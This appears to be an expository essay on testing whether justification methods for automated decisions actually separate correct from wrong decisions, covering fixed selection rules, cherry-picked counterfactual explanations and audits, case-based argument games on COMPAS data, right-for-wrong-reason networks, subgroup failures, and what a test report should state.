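A court can also commit, before it knows any label, to a rule that picks one group for each defendant. Suppose the rule is to cite the most specific group with at least 100 members. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 defendants, the court could defend either label for 300 people, because their criminal record supported one label and their current charge supported the other. Under the rule, the court has to cite the reoffending rate of people with the same record and charge. For these 300 people, that rate is close to the average, so the court can no longer defend either label.

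| | Free choice of group | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided cases | 300 | 0 |
| One-sided cases | 700 | 700 |
| Cases with no reason for either label | 0 | 300 |
| Correct decisions defended | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions defended | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The gap between the two defence rates stays at 30 points, but the likelihood ratio rises, so a reason is now better evidence that a label is correct. The drawback is that three in ten defendants get no reason.

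The rule only helps if the court fixed it in advance, and this is hard to check. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. In an example based on theirs, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the bank has promised to give the explanation with the fewest changes, it must give the first, which mentions her sex. But after looking at both, it can announce that it minimises the total size of the changes, measured on a common scale, and give the second. Both rules are standard, so the choice arouses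 no suspicion.

Hinns and colleagues also simulated audits. In one, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor, who had the code and the stated rule, found no explanations that broke the rule in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Average quality scores were little help, because the explanations that avoided sensitive features sometimes scored better than the unrestricted ones. Even an auditor who can reproduce every explanation can't rule out that the provider tried other, undisclosed settings. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A court could follow this advice by depositing its rule, code and random seeds with a regulator before it issues its first label.

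### Disclosing the best reason for the opposite decision

The court could instead keep its search as it is and give each defendant both its own reason and the strongest reason for the opposite label. This doesn't reduce the number of two-sided cases, but it shows defendants whether theirs is one, and therefore how strong the court's reason is as evidence.

The court has to search equally hard on both sides but has an obvious motive not to, so it needs a fixed rule for the search too. Seeing both sides can also make people doubt correct decisions, as some of the experiments with human judges found.

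In a two-sided case, the defendant needs to know that facts already on record support the opposite label, and a list of what would reverse the decision does not show this. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials and reports such a list for each decision. The list contains facts that would have to change or that are still unresolved.

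### Letting an opponent answer

Case-based argumentation includes an opponent as part of the method. It comes from research on AI and law, and imitates how lawyers argue from precedent. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) uses a version in which two imaginary players argue about a classifier's prediction. The proponent defends the prediction, the opponent attacks it, and both can cite past cases with known outcomes. The table adapts the paper's example of a telecommunications company that predicts whether a customer called Charlie will stay or leave.

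| Customer | Received a gift | Came to an event | Logins | Expensive plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | 5 | No | Stayed |
| Bob | Yes | No | 3 | Yes | Left |
| Charlie | No | Yes | 3 | No | ? |

Gifts, events and logins make customers more likely to stay, and an expensive plan makes them more likely to leave. Suppose the company also knows that coming to an event matters more than the other three facts combined. If the classifier predicts that Charlie will stay, the game goes like this:

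1. The proponent cites Alice, a similar customer who stayed.
2. The opponent objects that Charlie received no gift and logged in less often than Alice.
3. The proponent replies that Charlie came to an event and Alice didn't, which outweighs both differences.
4. The opponent cites a counter-precedent: Bob, who also resembles Charlie, left.
5. The proponent replies that Bob had an expensive plan and didn't come to an event.
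6. The opponent would like to reply that Charlie's missing gift outweighs these differences, but the company's ranking rules this out. The opponent has no moves left and loses.

The proponent has a winning strategy if it can answer everything the opponent can say. The method presents that strategy as the justification.

Now suppose the classifier predicts that Charlie will leave. The proponent cites Bob, and the opponent objects that Charlie has a cheaper plan and came to an event. The proponent's only reply is the missing gift, which isn't enough to win, so Charlie's case is one-sided.

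The original rules, however, also let the proponent reply that the differences don't matter, without naming anything that outweighs them. With this "empty" move, the proponent can also defend the prediction that Charlie will leave. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) explain in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* that the move guarantees a winning strategy, so the method can justify any prediction. They call the move a "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary default".

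In this form, the method is bound to fail the test, because its rules never let the opponent win. If a defence requires only a winning strategy, the method defends 100% of the decisions of the oracle, the random classifier and the inverted oracle. Every case is two-sided, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

The experiments in the two papers were not designed to reveal this. In 2023, Peters and colleagues investigated how to handle contradictory precedents. For each case in six datasets, including 6,000 COMPAS cases, they counted the closest precedents for its recorded outcome and how often a precedent dictated the opposite outcome. The COMPAS data had 492,176 of these conflicts, or about 82 per defendant. Preferring precedents that the other records supported reduced this number to zero. In a second experiment, they used a classifier's predictions about telecommunications customers as precedents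 instead of recorded outcomes, and got similar counts.

The recorded outcomes in the 2023 experiment are the decisions an oracle would make, but Peters and colleagues didn't compare them with random or wrong ones. In 2025, they used data on terrorist attacks to work out which features outweigh which others. They counted the resulting rankings and the features in each, without a random or oracle control.

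### A method that defends one decision per case

Peters and colleagues end the 2025 paper by noting that without the empty move, the argument game could classify cases by itself. The same is true of any method that defends exactly one decision in every case. Write *g*(*x*) for the decision it defends in case *x*. Then *g* is a classifier, and any other system's defence rate is simply the share of cases in which it agrees with *g*. If *g* has an accuracy of *a*, the method defends a share *a* of the oracle's decisions and 1 − *a* of the inverted oracle's, so its discriminating power is

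*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

The method could reach a discriminating power of 100 points only by predicting every outcome correctly, and it would then make the original system unnecessary.

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) built such a classifier in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. It drops the empty move and plays the game once for each outcome. If the proponent wins for only one outcome, the classifier chooses it; otherwise, it chooses the outcome that is more common in the data. The table shows the results for the version in which the ranking of features can vary from case to case.

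| Dataset | One-sided | Two-sided | Neither | Accuracy in one-sided cases | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy of always choosing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 86% | 12% | 2% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Telecommunications customers | 71% | 16% | 13% | 82% | 77% | 73% |
| Terrorist attacks | 76% | 12% | 12% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| COMPAS | 14% | 86% | 0% | 75% | 67% | 66% |

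Giving the opponent a real chance to win worked for three of the datasets but not for COMPAS, where 86% of cases were two-sided. Zhou and Joachims found 68.5% with their much simpler template, although the two studies prepared the data differently. Peters and colleagues' figures imply that the method would defend about 96.5% of the oracle's COMPAS labels and 89.5% of the inverted oracle's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08.

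The opponent also has a drawback, because someone has to decide which features outweigh which, and that ranking can determine the game's outcome. Peters and colleagues derived their ranking from the features that mattered most to a separate, opaque classifier, and they acknowledge that this leaves a black box in the process.

### When should the method replace the original system?

When two classifiers disagree about a case with two possible decisions, exactly one of them is right. So if all mistakes are equally bad, a justification method that is right in more than half of its disagreements with a classifier should replace that classifier. Suppose the method disagrees with a court's risk tool about 200 of 1,000 defendants and is right about 120 of them. Replacing the tool with the method would result in 40 fewer mistakes. It would also make the reasons faithful, because the argument would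 now produce the decision.

If the method is right about only 80 of the 200, the court should keep its tool, but the disagreements are still useful as a warning. If the tool is right about 580 of the other 800 defendants, it is 72.5% accurate when the method defends its label and only 60% accurate when the method doesn't.

Peters and colleagues suggest using the argument game for the one-sided cases and a more accurate classifier for the rest. On the one-sided COMPAS cases, the game was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a random forest, a standard model that combines many decision trees. On data the researchers had set aside for a final check, both were right 73% of the time.

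Peters and colleagues add that the game could still justify the backup classifier's predictions. For COMPAS, that would bring back the original problem in 86% of cases, because the game could justify whichever label the backup classifier gave. A court that used this arrangement should tell those defendants that the precedents support both labels. It could also settle these cases by a legal principle, such as the presumption of innocence, which Peters and colleagues mention as a possible default.

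### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

A method can separate right decisions from wrong ones and still misstate how the system made them. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) shows how this can happen. It repeated a 1993 study in which neural networks learned who qualified for a fictional benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions, including one on age and one on distance from the hospital. After training on 2,400 cases, the networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. But when applicants met every other condition, so that only age or only distance decided the outcome, the networks were right about half the time. They could do well on the ordinary cases because most unsuccessful applicants failed several conditions.

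Suppose a benefits office used such a network and justified its decisions with a program that applied the six conditions correctly. The program would justify every correct decision and no wrong one, so it would have perfect discriminating power. If the network refused a 50-year-old man who had also missed most of his contributions, the program might give his age as the reason. Both the refusal and the reason would be correct, even though age had hardly any influence on the network.

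The network could easily approve a later application by mistake if another 50-year-old met all the other conditions. The program would not justify that approval, but a tester would see this only if the sample included enough cases in which a single condition decided the outcome. Steging and colleagues recommend constructing such cases. They also did this for Dutch compensation law, using networks that were trained on 500 cases and were 98–99% accurate on ordinary test cases. When the only unmet condition was that the act could be attributed to the person, the most complex network wrongly ordered compensation 87.5% of the time. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but a larger model could also reach correct decisions for the wrong reasons.

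A justification can also be faithful when the decision is wrong. An official who decides by tossing a coin and admits it gives a faithful reason every time.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for language models that explain people's choices. A model may predict what someone will choose, or write a plausible rationale for the choice, without having identified why the person made it. Wang argues that the usual evidence supports claims that a model can predict choices or write plausible rationales much better than claims that it has identified people's reasons. People's own accounts have the same weakness. In a 2005 experiment that Wang cites, Johansson and colleagues secretly changed the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

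One check Wang proposes is to swap the outcome and see whether the model's account still fits, much as the assigned-answer test does. If a model explains the choice a person didn't make just as convincingly, its account is no evidence of why they made the real one. But passing the check wouldn't show that the account identifies what caused the real choice, because a model that was only good at predicting choices might also write a weaker rationale for an unlikely one.

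Wang therefore wants evidence about the particular cause given in the model's explanation. If the explanation is that someone refused a bet because they dislike losses, researchers could describe the same gains and losses differently and check whether the person's choice changes as the explanation implies. Wang accepts that a plausible rationale can be useful without such evidence, for example as a hypothesis to test.

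### Failures that an average hides

A method can also pass overall but fail for one group. Suppose a system makes a decision on each of 1,000 people and is right 70% of the time in each of two groups.

| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions defended | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong decisions defended | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
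| Chance that a defended decision is correct | 87.5% | 70% | 84% |

For people in Group B, a justification is no evidence that a decision is correct, even though the overall figures look respectable. Someone in that group who relied on the published average would think a defended decision had an 84% chance of being correct, when the true figure is 70%. This could happen if the records contained few people like those in Group B, so that the method had to cite broad groups that didn't resemble them.

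Small groups also make the problem harder to detect. The system makes only 60 mistakes in Group B, so the estimate that the method defends 80% of them has a margin of error of about ten points. Running the method on the inverted oracle's decisions for all 200 people would reduce the margin to about five and a half points, but the result would measure how often the method defends wrong decisions in general, not the mistakes this system tends to make.

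### What a report of the test should state

Wang proposes that researchers state exactly what they are claiming, which weaker explanations could account for their results, and where the claim applies. A report of a test with an oracle and a random classifier should be just as specific and state:

- which recorded outcome counts as correct, over what period, and what errors the records are known to contain
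- the real system's proportions of each decision, and how the random classifier matches them
- what a justification must satisfy, how many candidates the method can try per case, and who fixed the rule for choosing among them and when
- the numbers of two-sided cases, one-sided cases for each decision, and cases with no justification
- the defence rates of correct and wrong decisions, separately for each decision and each group, with margins of error
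- how many of the real system's own mistakes the method defends
- who judged the justifications, if people or models did, and how they judged the same decisions without them
- how many versions of the method the designers tried, and whether the final test used new cases
- whether anyone tested the justifications for faithfulness, and how
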